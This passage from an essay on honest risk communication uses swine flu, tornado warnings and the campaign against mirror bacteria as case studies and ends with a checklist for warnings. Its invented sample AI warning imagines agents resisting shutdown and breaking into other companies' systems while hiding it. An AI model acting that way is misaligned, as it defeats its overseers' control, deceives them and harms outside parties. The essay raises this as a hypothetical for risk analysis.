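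The researchers want policies against catastrophic risk and propose to win public support by talking about jobs, children and relationships. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could later help prevent extinction too. They admit that the plan may achieve only age limits for chatbots.

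In the dam example, the engineer is honest if she tells the villagers that repairs would dry out their cellars and that she also fears a collapse. She misleads them if she mentions only the cellars because she thinks they would vote against the repairs if they knew her real reason. They might have preferred to dry the cellars with a cheap pump. A campaigner can check her own honesty by asking whether she would still want the law if the extinction risk were zero, and whether she would mind her audience reading her strategy paper.

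Trippenbach and colleagues come close to failing it on one point. They explain that a vivid case, such as a teenager's suicide, leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend using such stories to raise AI's importance in politics, "regardless of how common they may be". The deaths are a good reason to regulate chatbots, and a campaigner can say so and give whatever figures exist on how often they happen. Hiding the larger aim is also risky in practice, because opponents who discover it can present every later child safety bill as a trick.

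### Saying how unsure you are

People who warn of disaster often worry that they will lose their audience if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a version of this worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. Participants noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range reduced their trust only slightly, while the vague wording reduced it more.

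That is encouraging, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for extinction as statisticians can for unemployment. A study of Covid advice is closer to the extinction case. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) told people how well eye protection worked and, in some versions, how good the evidence was. People who learned that the evidence was poor trusted the advice less than people who were told nothing about its quality. People may therefore believe someone more if she leaves out the weakness of her evidence, at least until somebody else points it out.

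John Kerr and colleagues found a similar temptation in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). British participants read either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. They considered the balanced message more trustworthy, especially if they had started out neutral or opposed, but those who read the persuasive message were more likely to vote for nuclear power. This gives a campaigner who needs votes soon a reason to be one-sided, though a scientist who expects to give advice for decades has more to lose if people stop trusting them.

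The most useful addition to an estimate such as Hubinger's would be a range and a note on where the number came from. A speaker can say in a few seconds, "About 10%, though 1% or 30% wouldn't surprise me, and this is a judgment, not a calculation." This keeps listeners from mistaking the number for a measurement and makes a misquotation easier to correct.

### Alarms that do not come true

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that resembled the virus of 1918. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), the official history by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, reports that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%. Yet the American health secretary wrote to the budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. The government vaccinated about 40 million people. No pandemic came, some of those vaccinated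 developed a paralysing illness, and officials stopped the programme in December. Preparing for a 10% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 may have been reasonable, but the secretary had presented a possibility as a forecast.

Tornadoes provide better evidence of the harm false alarms do, because there are so many warnings to study. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American regions and found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, there were 12% to 29% more deaths. Regions also differ in other ways, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

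In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made people more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. This makes sense, because a warm night makes "it will freeze" look like a mistake, but not "a 30% chance of frost".

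Even if a warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe is exactly right, the catastrophe usually won't happen. Anyone who issues such a warning should say so at the time and put a date on it, so that people can later tell an honest 10% estimate from a failed prophecy. Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade is risky because many listeners will remember the date and forget the word "could".

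A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If everyone agrees not to build something, nobody will learn whether it was dangerous. This may well happen with the warning about mirror bacteria.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life have left-handed and right-handed forms, which contain the same parts but, like gloves, aren't interchangeable. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all the handed molecules would be reversed. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, but chemists might eventually build one.

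The idea that mirror life could be dangerous is old. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a talk to a scientific workshop, cited a 1992 letter in *Science* which warned that mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life and urged anyone planning to make it to think about this first, but few did. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that about 30 biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist among them, met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the American government to fund, and chose mirror bacteria.

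At about the same time, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological dangers. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, and hoped to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the specialists he asked. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant after the 2019 meeting to work towards mirror life, joined the group.

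They published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a technical report of 299 pages. In the manuscript of the article, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, set out the argument in steps:

- Many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions could too, both in nature and inside animals.
- Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them.
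- Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that help to trigger a response, and didn't reliably produce antibodies.
- Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
- Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but nobody could spread them across the whole living world.

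"Confronting risks of mirror life" gave no probability. It said its authors "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, that their analysis was necessarily uncertain, and that most of them had been sceptical at first. It said the ability to build mirror life was probably at least ten years away, and it invited experts to send arguments and evidence it hadn't considered. It recommended that nobody create mirror life, and that no funder pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but asked for no new limits on work with individual mirror molecules for medicines.

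### What the critics said

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling in which natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Adamala and colleagues, who had expected this objection, accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at finding food but think that having fewer predators might make up for it. Also, being outcompeted in a pond wouldn't show whether mirror bacteria could grow in a lung whose defences can't detect them.

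Other critics point out that sugars called glycans already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in germs, and that the immune system can recognise both. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and that people should distinguish them from mirror molecules. He wants to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it might produce medicines more cheaply. Adamala would stop just short of building one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly easy.

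Evans et al. (2025) agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but call the warning "strong but incomplete" because it didn't say which earlier technologies to allow. That is a little harsh, since the warning lists several kinds of work that should continue. But it doesn't mention ribosomes, which people now disagree about most. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* would stop research well before it becomes dangerous, even if that means losing useful discoveries, so that nobody with bad intentions could complete the last few steps.

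Esvelt says that no one has made a serious attempt to refute the central claim. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a September 2025 workshop in Washington, shows more uncertainty. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Others listed basic open questions, including whether mirror organisms could survive in nature and how quickly an immune system would respond to them. Ellington, the sceptic, suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

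### What people decided

Ornes reports that by the spring of 2026 UNESCO had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had announced they would not pay for research leading to a mirror cell. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks.

People agreed less about stricter measures. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (University of Kent, 2025) describes a meeting where 80% of those polled thought governments should already be considering regulation. But only 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure.

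*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised the American government to start work on laws and treaties because these take so long. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026), however, reported that governments had not yet set out any policy response. The paper recommends that officials explain the subject in accessible language, use analogies carefully and prepare for objections.

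### Why this warning was easier to examine

The 1992 letter and the 2024 article made much the same claim, but chemists had made great progress in between, so the danger was no longer purely theoretical. The later warning also gave critics 299 pages to dispute, and an ecologist could challenge the part about predators without knowing anything about antibodies.

Researchers can also test several steps without building the organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror proteins or measure how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked the public to forecast developments in the field, to help identify the scientific milestones on the way to mirror life. AI researchers can study today's models in a similar way. But Soares answers objections about viruses and missile silos by saying that the AI would think of something, and nobody answers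 objections about mirror bacteria that way, because bacteria can't plan.

Some of the people giving the warning had worked towards the technology, so they were arguing against their own earlier plans. The essay *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* gives the eminence of the 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, as one of two things that overcame a specialist's initial doubts. Their eminence and their change of mind are both reasons to read the report. But anyone the argument failed to convince would not have signed, so their agreement doesn't show how specialists in general would judge it.

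Open Philanthropy paid for Esvelt's early research. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. The workshop gave critics plenty of opportunity to make their case, but a review requested by people unconnected with the warning would be more reassuring.

The warning also has a weakness. Its authors will change their minds if they see compelling evidence of safety, but they don't say which experiment would provide it. If the only convincing test is to release a mirror bacterium, the invitation to refute them is less useful than it seems. They could fix this by naming, say, three results with mirror molecules that would lead them to relax the ban.

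The warning about mirror bacteria may also owe its success more to how little it required anyone to give up than to how it was written. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. A foundation that refuses to fund such work gives up almost nothing. AI companies asked to stop would have to give up products that earn billions, and even a well-written warning might not persuade them.

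### A checklist for warnings

The National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides, opens with a four-line summary. It states that scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, that the bacteria would have little practical benefit but could pose an unprecedented risk, that the world should discuss and govern this now, and that nobody should create them. The summary gives the claim and the recommended action, but not the reasons, how confident the speaker is, or what would change the speaker's mind.

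A warning about AI that covered all five might look like this. The details are invented:

- What is the claim? "Within ten years, AI agents may be able to resist being switched off, and they could then kill most people."
- What are the reasons? "Agents trained on long tasks have already broken into other companies' systems and tried to hide it. I think stronger agents will do this more skilfully. Nobody has shown that they would go on to kill people, and that is the weakest step."
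- How confident is the speaker? "About 5%. It's a judgment, and neither 0.5% nor 20% would surprise me."
- What would change her mind? "If break-ins per thousand test runs fell for three years while agents became more capable, I would halve my estimate. If they rose after each repair, I would double it."
- What should the listener do? "Support a law that requires a licence before a company connects its most capable agents to the internet. I would want that law even if I were wrong about extinction, because the break-ins already do damage."
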